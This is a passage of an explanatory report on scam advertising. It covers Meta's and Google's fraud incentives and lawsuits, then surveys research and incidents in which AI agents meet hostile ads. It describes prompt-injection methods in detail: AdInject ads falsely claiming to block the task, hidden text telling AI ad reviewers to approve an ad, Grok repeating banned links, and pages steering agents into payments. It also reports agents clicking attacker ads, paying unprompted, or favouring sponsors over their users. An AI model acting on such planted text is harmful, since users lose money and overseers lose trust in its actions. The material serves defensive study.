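Only about 7% of the blocked or removed ads fell under the policies linked to scams. The total also covers policies on trademarks, gambling, adult content and other subjects, so it is a poor measure of fraud.

The report also states its best-known figure in two ways. In one place it says that Google blocked over 99% of policy-violating ads before they were served. In another it says that, of the 8.3 billion ads Google blocked or removed, it stopped over 99% before anyone saw them. The data can support only the second version, since Google can't count the violations it never noticed. If two networks each catch 1,000 bad ads, 990 of them before anyone sees them, both can report a rate of 99%, even if one misses another ten bad ads and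 the other misses 10,000.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. PPC Land reports that Google suspended 12.7 million advertiser accounts in 2023, 39.2 million in 2024 and 24.9 million in 2025. Google attributes the 2025 fall to its Gemini models, which it says detect an advertiser's intent more precisely, and says that wrongful suspensions fell by 80%. That may well be right, but suspensions would also fall if fewer scammers tried to advertise or if more of them got past the checks.

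A network could estimate how many harmful ads it misses, and how often people see them, by having reviewers thoroughly investigate a random sample of the ads people see and the pages behind them. Google's report contains no such estimate. Meta had made an internal estimate of how many scam ads its users saw, but the public learned of it only when Reuters obtained company documents.

### What Meta's internal documents say

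On 6 November 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. According to a December 2024 document, Meta's platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Annual revenue from these ads was about $7 billion, according to another document.

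Meta's systems had often already flagged the advertisers responsible, but banned them only if they were at least 95% certain to be committing fraud. A high threshold protects honest businesses but also lets many fraudulent ones keep advertising. If the system correctly rated each of 100 advertisers as 90% likely to be fraudulent, banning them all would wrongly remove about ten honest businesses, while banning none would let about 90 fraudulent ones continue. Meta's tolerance of repeated violations was harder to explain as caution. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some large spenders could accumulate more than 500 strikes.

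Below the 95% threshold, Meta charged suspected fraudsters more to win its ad auctions, a measure it called "penalty bids". The higher price makes a scam less profitable and should reduce the number of people who see it, but Meta also earns more from each scam ad that still runs. If the surcharge drove away a fifth of the suspect ads and raised the price of the rest by a quarter, Meta's revenue from them would not change. The legal publication Lawfare argued that the policy was as likely to encourage Meta to accept risky ads as to prevent scammers from placing them. According to Stone, scam reports fell and advertising revenue dropped slightly in tests, which suggests that the policy drove some scammers away.

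According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. That limit included lost revenue from honest ads blocked by mistake as well as from scams. In China, an anti-fraud team cut the share of revenue from banned ads from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%.

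Stone told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" that distorted Meta's approach. He said the 10.1% estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to provide it. He also said the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit and the Chinese team had always been temporary. He pointed to 134 million scam ads removed so far in 2025 and a 58% fall in user reports of scam ads over 18 months.

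Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questioned how much the fall in reports was worth celebrating. The doubt is reasonable, because in 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, and people who get no response may stop reporting. Still, the documents describe a company that wanted less fraud but would accept only a gradual loss of the income from it. Meta aimed to cut the share of its revenue from scams and other prohibited ads from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

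### When inspection pays

A simple formula captures much of this incentive. A network that looks only at its own costs inspects an ad when

probability of harm × loss the network bears > cost of inspection.

In a hypothetical example, one ad in 1,000 is harmful, and thoroughly inspecting an ad costs $0.50. Each harmful ad causes $2,000 in losses. The network bears $20 of that in refunds and complaints, and the ad's victims bear the rest.

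| Whose losses count | Loss from a harmful ad | Expected loss per ad | Worth inspecting at $0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | $20 | 0.001 × $20 = $0.02 | No |
| Everyone's | $2,000 | 0.001 × $2,000 = $2.00 | Yes |

Inspecting every ad would save $1.50 per ad overall, but the network would lose 48 cents on each, so it doesn't inspect, even if nobody there wishes the victims harm. The network would break even on inspection if it bore $500 of the $2,000 loss, or a quarter.

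A network can inspect some ads and not others, and the formula also shows which ones it will choose. With $20 at stake, this network inspects an ad only if the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 40. If it bore the whole loss, it would inspect any ad with a probability above 1 in 4,000. It therefore lets through ads between those two levels without inspection, even though the expected benefit to society of inspecting them would exceed the cost.

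Two things weaken the incentive further. First, inspections can fail. If cloaking defeats half of them, each inspection prevents half as much harm on average, and the network would have to bear $1,000 of the loss before it would pay for inspections. Second, the network earns money from harmful ads. If it makes $30 from an average harmful ad and bears $20 of the loss, it would be financially better off not detecting the ad, even if inspection were free.

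Meta's documents contain a real comparison of this kind. One from November 2024 says that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", and that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement over scam ads. In another, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. According to the first document, Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy. The comparison leaves out costs that don't come from regulators. Stone argued that neither users nor honest advertisers want scams on the platform. If scams drive either group away, Meta loses income. This gives Meta some reason to inspect ads, but the loss is gradual and hard to trace to any one ad.

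Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could eventually reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, because it would have to turn away advertisers who remained unverified. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, a 4.8% loss would be about $7.9 billion a year, more than the verification itself would cost.

### Laws that require checks or shift the losses

A government can change the result by making the network bear more of the loss or by requiring advertiser verification regardless of cost, and Taiwan did both. A 2023 law required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. In 2024, regulators dissatisfied with Meta's response extended the requirement to all advertisers and told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for ignoring the rule would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company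 hurried to comply.

In the invented example, the network would inspect ads only if its expected cost per harmful ad rose by $480. A $180,000 fine for one in every 375 harmful ads would raise it by that much. A regulator therefore doesn't have to find most of the scams, provided the penalty is large and the threat is credible. Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations in 2025. Its digital ministry told Reuters that investment scam ads had fallen by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. Those declines can't be attributed to verification alone, because Taiwan's other measures included scanning Meta's ads with its own AI and running a public reporting portal.

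A national rule can also push harm abroad. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, its system showed them more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. According to internal analyses, both the revenue and the harm moved to those countries.

At the end of 2025, only a few markets, including Taiwan and Singapore, required platforms to verify all advertisers. Meta's documents describe a "playbook" for delaying such rules elsewhere. Its first step is to offer voluntary verification and ask for time to see how it works. In Japan, Meta's staff repeatedly searched the company's public ad library in the ways they expected regulators to, and deleted the scams they found. This made the problem look smaller than it was. Japan did not introduce the verification requirement Meta had feared. Stone denied that Meta tried to stall regulation and said there was nothing misleading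 about removing scam ads.

Making platforms repay victims would change their incentives more directly. According to one internal analysis, possible rules in Europe and Britain could cost Meta as much as $9.3 billion by making it liable for its users' scam losses. Universal verification could cost up to $9.9 billion in its first year, so liability on a similar scale might make it worth paying for.

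In the United States, the question is mostly before the courts. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta over scam ads in April 2026 and disputes that the law gives Meta such broad immunity, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). Meta has also argued that its terms of service don't promise "the impossible task" of shielding every user from misleading content, as MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports.

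Private plaintiffs have struggled. In July 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed two proposed class actions against Meta over fraudulent stock schemes that had cost investors nearly $30 million. The judge followed a recent ruling that federal securities law bars such state-law claims, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. The next month, a judge called Meta's case for dismissing another suit "very compelling", Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports. Two financial professionals had brought that suit because scammers impersonated them in ads. People continue to file new cases. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026) covers a September suit by three people who say they lost money to cryptocurrency scams.

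Governments have begun to sue under consumer protection law. California's Santa Clara County filed a case in May 2026, and on 22 October Rhode Island became the first state to do so. In *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office alleges that Meta helped create, refine and target fraudulent ads while telling the public that it worked hard to prevent them. The focus on Meta's own conduct matters because Section 230 shields platforms from liability for content that others provide. Meta's AI tool gave this kind of help in Horwitz's test, proposing ten new versions of his ad, including one that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system".

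Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* that the state is seeking a penalty for each violation, refunds for consumers, the return of Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor. If the state wins, refunds would make Meta bear losses that now fall on victims, and returning the profits would remove the income that makes a harmful ad worth keeping.

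## Experiments in which AI agents meet ads

The lawsuits over scam ads concern people who believed an ad and lost money. AI agents can also act on ads, and since 2025 researchers have tested when they do, using both ordinary and hostile ads. The tests with ordinary ads also matter for security, because a hostile ad can work only if the agent notices it and finds a reason to act on it.

### Which ordinary ads agents notice

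For *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl copied the website of an Austrian newspaper, the Tiroler Tageszeitung, and filled it with banners, videos, cookie dialogues and subscription offers. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash with Browser Use, open-source software that lets a model operate a browser mainly through the page's structure. Each model attempted ten tasks ten times, for 300 trials. The team also tried OpenAI's Operator, which works from screenshots.

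When a task called for a subscription, the agents used the "Subscribe" link at the top of the page or an order strip at the bottom. They never clicked the large banners at the sides, even when the banner's image included a picture of a button. When the researchers laid a real button over the banner, GPT-4o and Claude clicked it in seven of ten runs and Gemini in five. With descriptive text placed off the screen, where software can read it but a person can't, every model clicked in nine or ten of ten runs. Operator used only the "Subscribe" link, whether or not the banner had a button.

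The agents also gave up early. When asked for a discount code that was ten screens down a page, they scrolled between 0.7 and 2.5 times on average, and none found it.

One ad, which offered a discount on subscriptions and a chance to win a trip, got the agents to spend money. The user had asked them to enter any sweepstake on the site, and GPT-4o and Claude took out a paid subscription in all ten runs and Gemini in seven. The prompt had included invented card details "if you need it", which an agent could reasonably take as permission to pay. But the agents paid only when the purchase looked like a required step in what the user had asked for, and did not subscribe when a paywall merely made a task harder. Pressure made them less willing to comply. All three models refused a cookie dialogue full of urgent, manipulative language in every trial, although Claude and Gemini always accepted the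 plainer ones.

An agent that only reads and reports may never mention an ad. The 2026 preprint *When Bots Browse* describes a test in which researchers put product references into three live articles in 15 formats, most of them data or markup that a person would not see. Across ten agents, 87.6% of format-agent combinations produced no mention of the product. Five agents missed a visible recommendation in the text, and nine missed a sponsored paragraph that appeared only when a browser displayed the page. The last result fits Chen and colleagues' finding that fetching agents miss content added by scripts.

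The test used three articles and a list of mostly hidden formats, which can't support the preprint's suggestion that agents can't see 80–90% of the web's commercial content. One agent reported none of the formats when given a neutral prompt and four when the prompt had a commercial slant, which shows how much the results depend on the request. A model is therefore likely to take in more advertising when shopping than when summarising the news.

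### Sponsored tags, endorsements and praise

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), researchers had agents choose products in an imitation online shop. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and tags to separate a tag's effect from the product's quality. The table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Tag on the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
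|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Sponsored | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick", an endorsement by the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models slightly penalised sponsored products and strongly favoured endorsed ones. The same pattern appeared when a plain-text list of products replaced the web page.

An advertiser can still gain from a sponsored listing, because it buys a better position. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. In the study's statistical model, the sponsored tag multiplies Claude's odds of choosing a product by about 0.87. That would lower the product's share in the top row from about 22.5% to 20%, still more than four times its share at the bottom. Telling the agents to ignore position did not remove the effect of position.

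These results give a dishonest seller a reason to imitate an endorsement. A small test in *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this can work. Agents chose among three packs of Diet Pepsi, and the researchers added false promotional claims to the picture of the least popular one without changing any text. Its share of choices rose from 10% to 76.67%. When the page also displayed a low rating for that pack, its share was still 23.33%.

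Plain praise can also sway an agent. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with directories where agents look up tools, such as a weather service. The tools' providers write the listings themselves. Agents gave checkable claims no more weight than empty praise. The order of the listings mattered here too. When two listings were identical, the first one's share of the choices was about 72 percentage points higher, although Claude tended to prefer the second.

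The small penalty for sponsored products applies only if the agent receives the label. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) collected 6,499 paid items from the results that public tools return to agents, and only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label. Experiments with clearly tagged products therefore provide little evidence about how agents treat most of those ads.

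An agent may also work for someone other than its user. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits a study in which the company running an assistant nudged it towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the 23 models in that study recommended the expensive flight. Such a case involves no outside attacker, and checks on advertisers would not detect it.

### AdInject: an ad that poses as a step in the task

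*AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested hostile ads under limits that a real advertiser would face. The attacker could not see or question the agent and did not know what the user wanted. The ad could contain text, images and a link but no code, so all it could do directly was open another page when clicked. The researchers modelled its layout on the example formats of AdSense, Google's service for placing ads on websites.

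The ad's text said that it was blocking content the agent needed for its task and that clicking a button would remove the ad. The button instead opened the advertiser's page. Wang and colleagues counted each click as a successful attack, so the attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent clicked.

The team took 72 tasks from VisualWebArena, which consists of copies of shops, forums and similar sites, and 43 browser tasks from OSWorld, which tests agents on a full computer. On VisualWebArena, the basic agent received the page as an accessibility tree, as that tree with a screenshot, or as a screenshot with numbered labels on every clickable element.

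| Model, VisualWebArena | Tree only | Tree and screenshot | Labelled screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.15% | 93.51% | 93.99% |
| Claude 3.7 | 37.92% | 66.67% | 53.24% |
| Claude 3.5 | 31.49% | 67.13% | 39.82% |

GPT-4o clicked after about one step on average when given the tree and a screenshot. On OSWorld, its rates ranged from 78% to 96%, while the two Claude models' rates ranged from 36% to 84%. UI-TARS, a smaller model built to operate screens, had the lowest rates, at 22% and 24%.

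In most settings, the click did not stop the agent from finishing its work. GPT-4o, given the tree and a screenshot, completed 45.83% of its tasks with the hostile ad present and 44.90% without it. A user who checked only whether the agent had done the job would not have known that it had also visited the attacker's page.

With labelled screenshots, GPT-4o's rate fell from 94% to 38% when the researchers halved the ad from 8% to 4% of the screen. Enlarging the ad beyond 8% barely raised the rate. The rate was 77% with a banner and 81% with a sidebar ad, so the attack did not depend on a pop-up.

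Tailoring the ad to the site also helped. The team had a model look at each site's home page, guess what visitors might want and rewrite the ad to match. Claude 3.7's rate with the tree alone rose from 37.92% to 63.89%. An advertiser who buys space on a chosen site could make the same guesses without any data about individual users.

These models are now outdated. The researchers' software also inserted the ad into every page the browser loaded, so the agent was certain to encounter it. A real attacker would first have to get the ad through an ad network's review and win auctions. The false claim was visible in the ad, so a reviewer could have found it without opening the landing page.

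### Why the disguise worked and a command failed

Wang and colleagues ran four other ads for comparison, on VisualWebArena with the tree and a screenshot:

| Ad | GPT-4o clicked | Claude 3.7 clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coffee ad | 0% | 0% |
| Command to drop all earlier instructions and click | 0% | 0% |
| Guess at what the user had asked for | 4.17% | 3.24% |
| Fake virus warning | 20.83% | 1.39% |
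| Claim that the ad blocked the task | 93.51% | 66.67% |

The coffee ad shows that the agents did not click ads out of habit. The failed command was a crude prompt injection that openly told the model to abandon the user's task. A model trained to rank trusted instructions above untrusted ones can easily recognise that conflict.

The successful ad presented itself as a way to continue the user's task, not abandon it, and the agent was in effect choosing each step by whether it would advance that task. The ad's claim was also plausible, since real websites do put pop-ups in the way and closing them is normally the right thing to do. The model only had to believe a false statement about the page, which it could do without mistaking the ad for its user.

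The comparison can't prove this explanation, because the five ads differed in wording as well as strategy. But an experiment in *Who Pays the Price?* supports it. Its benchmark, StakeBench, hides instructions in the reviews, ratings and seller information of an imitation shop. In one part, the planted text was meant to make the agent buy the attacker's product. The attack succeeded in 71% of runs with the agent software BrowserUse and 79% with NanoBrowser when the product was the kind the user wanted, but in only 31% and 28% when it was a different kind. When the attacker wanted something other than a purchase, the rate fell to 6% with BrowserUse but stayed at 28% with NanoBrowser.

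The sweepstake in the newspaper experiment worked in a similar way, although nobody designed it as an attack. In each case the agent did something harmful or risky because the page presented it as part of the task. Human visitors who pasted a command to pass a fake CAPTCHA made the same mistake.

### Warning the agent

The simplest defence is to tell the agent to be careful. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o one of three warnings, placed either next to the user's task or in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Without a warning, the agent clicked in 93.51% of trials.

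| Warning | Next to the task | In the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Beware of distracting content | 93.51% | 93.99% |
| Ignore ads and don't interact with them | 92.60% | 92.60% |
| The same, and don't click this ad's button | 56.94% | 89.35% |

The general warnings had almost no effect. One possible reason is that the ad described the click as a way to get rid of an ad, so clicking could look like compliance to a model told to avoid ads.

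Only the warning that identified the button helped much, and only when it was placed next to the task. Even then, the agent clicked in more than half of the trials. The warning also required the defender to know the ad's wording in advance. An attacker can easily change that wording, just as the attackers in 2011 moved to new domains faster than defenders could add them to blocklists. Wang and colleagues tested the warnings only on GPT-4o, so newer models may follow them better.

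### What later tests measured

Researchers have since tested newer models, but their tests differ from AdInject's and from one another in ways that can change the results more than the choice of model does.

StakeBench placed its attacks in content that sellers and reviewers control, and none of the attacks was an ad. It tested two agent programs, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action, such as cancelling an order or disclosing an address.

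In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used ads as one of five ways to deliver an attack. They tested eight models on existing imitations of nine websites, including Walmart, GitHub and YouTube. In the ad condition, a promoted card or corner ad offered a shortcut or help with the task. An agent that clicked reached a second page with more planted text meant to get it to complete a harmful action. Software then checked the state of the website to see whether the harm had occurred and was still in place at the end. The attacking program, also called ANGLER, learned from its failures, for example by rewriting an ad that the agent had seen but not clicked.

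Anthropic tests its own browser agents against an adaptive attacker. For results published with Claude Opus 4.5, it gave the attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and reported the success rate among attacks the model encountered.

| Test | Where the hostile text was | Did the attacker adapt? | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdInject, 2025 | An ad on every page | No | A click |
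| StakeBench, 2026 | Reviews, ratings and seller information | No | The harmful action |
| ANGLER's ad condition, 2026 | A sponsored slot | Yes | Harm still in place at the end, with clicks counted separately |
| Anthropic's browser test, 2025 | Web content in test environments | Yes | An attack that worked, out of those encountered |

GPT-4o clicked in 93.51% of AdInject's trials and 56.3% of ANGLER's ad trials, although both gave it the accessibility tree and a screenshot. Comparing these rates directly is misleading because AdInject's ad claimed to be blocking the agent, while ANGLER's only offered help. The lower rate doesn't mean the model had become safer. In a separate ANGLER condition, where pop-ups posed as required checks, GPT-4o clicked in 83.3% of trials.

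### Results for newer models

StakeBench's hidden instructions succeeded in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs, depending on the combination of model and agent program. Neither the model nor the program alone explained the success rate. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised it by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse. Attacks on the user succeeded in about half of the runs but noticeably disrupted the user's task in fewer than a fifth, so many victims would have been harmed even as the agent did what they asked.

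An agent that navigates better can be easier to attack. When BrowserUse had to search the shop and find the product itself, one kind of attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs. When it started at the planted text, the rate rose to 97.2%. In many of the runs that began with a search, the agent apparently avoided the attack only because it never reached the planted text.

ANGLER's ad condition gives the clearest comparison between older and newer models, because it tested all eight against the same kind of attack using the same agent software.

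| Model | Clicked the ad | Completed the harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 8.3% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 55.9% | 38.1% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 54.3% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 34.8% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| All eight models | 34.6% | 13.9% |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost never clicked the ads, and no attack on them succeeded, which is a real improvement over GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5V-Turbo also dates from 2026 but had the worst result of all, so newness alone does not explain the improvement. Huang and colleagues divided 900 attempts per model among the five kinds of attack, so an attack with a measured success rate of zero could still succeed occasionally.

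The table also shows that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both GLM models clicked at nearly the same rate, but the share of trials that ended in harm ranged from 6.6% to 38.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually abandoned the malicious path after the click. A click alone can still matter outside the experiment. ANGLER's agents could not leave the imitation website, but on the open web, the ad could take an agent to a page that the attacker controls completely and that might attack the browser as soon as it loads.

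The two most resistant models each still carried out the malicious goal in roughly a third of trials or more when the attacker added text to the user's own request. An ad can't normally add text there, but the result suggests that the models relied on where an instruction came from as well as what it asked them to do.

### Developers' own figures

Anthropic's figures from late 2025 show how much safeguards add to a model's own resistance to attack. Without extra safeguards, browser attacks succeeded at rates from 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.8% against two Sonnet models. With Anthropic's improved safeguards, the rates for all four models tested fell to between 1.4% and 2.4%. Most of the gain for Opus 4.5 therefore came from the safeguards, which a company building its own agent on the same model might not have.

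In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report published with the model in July 2026, Anthropic said that resistance to prompt injection had improved more than any other area of agent safety. According to The Decoder, no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

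Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but if each scenario counts as an independent trial, it is still statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%. In an invented example, an attacker who buys a million ad views by agents and succeeds in only one in a thousand would have a thousand victims. ScamClub's crude ads also succeeded through volume. However, the developers' tests use attacks chosen for their strength, so an ordinary hostile ad would probably succeed less often.

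An attack's success depends on the number of attempts as well as the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, that chance reached 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the overall chance would have passed 78.6% within nine attempts. The slower rise suggests that some situations were easy to exploit, while attacks almost always failed in others. An attacker with an advertising account can search for the easily exploited situations by running many versions of an ad.

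An attack that a developer did not think to test can also work on a finished product. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), from the same month as Opus 5, describes one that made three real browser agents click on an element the attacker chose. One of them was Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The planted text imitated the labels that the agents' software attaches to buttons and links. In the example, an agent reading product reviews mistook the text for a button that would show more reviews. As with AdInject, the attack disguised the click as the next step in the user's task.

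### Steering an agent without giving it an instruction

Most of these attacks contain something that a defender could in principle recognise, such as a planted instruction or a false button. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, tested an attack in which the listing itself contains only true statements and breaks no platform's rules. The listing mentions an unfamiliar term that may prompt the agent to search the web. If the agent does search, pages that the attacker has planted falsely claim that the listing is a safer choice than its competitors.

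The researchers asked eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to rank seven listings for beauty products, supplements, jobs or rental homes. They supplied the misleading search result themselves instead of planting pages on the real web, so the experiment does not measure how often an agent's search would find such a page. With that result in view, the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved the attacker's listing up in most categories. GPT-5.4 and the Grok models moved it up little or not at all, and sometimes ranked it lower.

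The models that were easiest to steer were also among those most likely to look up the unfamiliar term. In other settings, a careful assistant should look up an unknown safety risk. Filters for injected instructions would find nothing, because neither the listing nor the web page contains instructions for the agent.

When asked directly whether the term and the story behind it were real, most models identified them as fake almost every time. But while ranking the listings, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned possible manipulation in at most 10% of cases. The models could barely distinguish the invented terms from real ones that had come into use since February 2026, after their training data ended, so telling agents to distrust every unfamiliar term would not solve the problem.

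Davidson and colleagues also read the rules of 15 platforms that host listings. All 15 required sellers to tell the truth about what they offered, and none prohibited content designed to steer an AI agent.

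## Instructions planted for AI ad reviewers and agents

Researchers wrote the attacks in these experiments, but attackers have also planted instructions for AI models on live websites. At least one page targeted software that reviews ads. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes this page in detail. Unit 42, which first reported the page in December 2025, is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells defences against such attacks.

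The page advertised glasses with supposed military technology. It offered a fake discount, displayed invented comments and sent buyers to a separate checkout site. Its code also contained text hidden from visitors and disguised as new system instructions. This text included an order for the reviewing model to approve the ad and a claim that a compliance team had already checked it.

Unit 42 counted 24 such attempts on the page, which the attackers had labelled by method in the code. Some made the text invisible through its size, colour or position. Others encoded it, translated it or used a script to assemble it after a delay, when a quick scan might have ended. One imitated the format a reviewing program might use to record its result, so that the record would show an approval. Repeating a message in many forms helps against filters, because one copy getting through may be enough, but it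 helps much less against a model that recognises the message itself.

Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed ad reviewer, although it calls this one a "bypass" in a heading of its report. The page is good evidence that somebody expected an AI model to review the ad and tried to influence the verdict. Unit 42 doesn't name an ad network that reviewed it, so we can't tell whether the attempt reached an AI reviewer.

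### Why an AI reviewer can be a target

A cloaker has to recognise the reviewer in order to show it an innocent-looking page. An attacker who plants instructions can send everyone the same page and try to change the reviewer's decision, so disguising the reviewer as a customer doesn't help. But the page the reviewer sees then contains evidence of the attack, because hidden instructions to approve an ad have no honest purpose.

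Older scanners looked for hostile code and did not interpret an ad's wording, so it could not influence them. A language model does interpret the wording, which lets it judge whether an offer sounds fraudulent but also means it may follow an instruction in the text. A human reviewer might believe the claim about the compliance team, but would be unlikely to mistake a line on the page for new orders from an employer.

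An attacker may also gain from a review that simply fails. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, studied planted instructions against AI models that judge whether a website is a phishing site. They sorted the attacks by aim:

- making the site look legitimate, for example as security training
- giving the model a different role or different criteria
- triggering the model's own safety rules so that it refuses to answer
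- spoiling the format of the answer so that the next program can't read it
- using up the system's time and computing budget with pointless work

Koide and colleagues found that even state-of-the-art models were vulnerable in controlled tests and on real phishing sites. An attacker can achieve the last three aims without convincing the model that the site is honest. The effect on an ad would depend on what the network does when its AI reviewer returns no usable answer. If the ad stayed up until a person looked at it, as flagged ads from Meta's protected Chinese accounts did, an attacker would only need to confuse the model to keep the ad running until then.

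Attackers have tried similar tricks on other AI checkers. Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes malware containing text meant to make AI security tools classify it as harmless, but the attempt failed. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* reports that scammers hid text in phishing emails to try to bypass AI filters.

### Malicious links that Grok repeated

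Scammers on X, formerly Twitter, got the platform's AI assistant, Grok, to spread malicious links without planting any instructions. Nati Tal of Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, described the method in September 2025. X's promoted posts can contain text, images or video, but not links. According to The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025), the scammers promoted videos with adult content as bait and put a link in the small "From:" field below the video. They then replied to the post and asked Grok where the video came from, and Grok answered with the link.

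The links led through dubious ad networks to fake CAPTCHAs and password-stealing malware, among other things. Guardio found hundreds of accounts doing this within a few days, each making hundreds or thousands of similar posts before X suspended it. The method therefore got Grok to display many links that X had banned from ads, but the article doesn't report how many people followed them or installed anything.

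Grok had correctly answered an ordinary question from the data attached to the post. Training a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text would not have prevented this, because the text contained none. The main weakness was in X's ad checks. ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X’s Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* (2025) explains that X's systems did not scan the "From:" field for links. An ad reviewer needs to check every field that a person or a model can read, including those people rarely notice. X could also have checked each link before Grok repeated it, which would also have covered links from ordinary posts.

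Grok's involvement made the links more useful to the scammers. Tal pointed out that the links now appeared under a widely seen ad in a post from an account the system trusted, which also improved their standing with search engines. Global Current News reported that Tal contacted X and got unofficial confirmation that Grok's engineers knew of the problem.

### Pages that steer agents into payments

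*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes two live campaigns aimed at AI agents. It comes from Zscaler, which sells defences against such attacks. Both campaigns attracted visitors by manipulating search results, not by buying ads.

The first site posed as documentation for programming software. Text hidden from human visitors and data meant for search engines described a $3 developer licence as the way to fix an error. An agent trying to finish a programming task might therefore pay for the licence as a routine step. AdInject's ad used the same kind of disguise when it claimed to be blocking the agent's task. The documentation page also offered cryptocurrency as a payment option and then produced a fake access key. Zscaler traced similar sites through ten software repositories belonging to the same attacker.

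Zscaler built its own agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, then ran it with 26 models in a test environment that used no real money. Four of the models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct models to treat the imitation as the official site. Zscaler asked the same 26 models which pages they could trust and varied the other information the models could see.

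| What the model had besides the fake page | Models that judged the fake page legitimate |
|---|---|
| The genuine DeBank site | None |
| Other web sources, but not the genuine site | GPT-5.4 |
| Nothing | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

These results come from Zscaler's own test environment, although Zscaler called them evidence of "measurable real-world impact". The cryptocurrency wallet in the first campaign had received real payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler thought they might date from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the requested amount would not have proved that an agent had paid, because the page showed human developers the same payment options.

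An attempted attack can easily be recorded publicly as a successful one. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes "financial losses" to the two campaigns. The entry labels its summary as AI-generated. Zscaler documented the pages and the test payments, but it did not document any agent losing money outside its tests.

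### Adware made of instructions

Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (3 November 2026) introduced the term "prompt adware" for advertising that works by changing an agent's standing instructions. It achieves something similar to traditional adware, which is a program that displays ads on a computer, but it does so with ordinary sentences in the files that contain those instructions.

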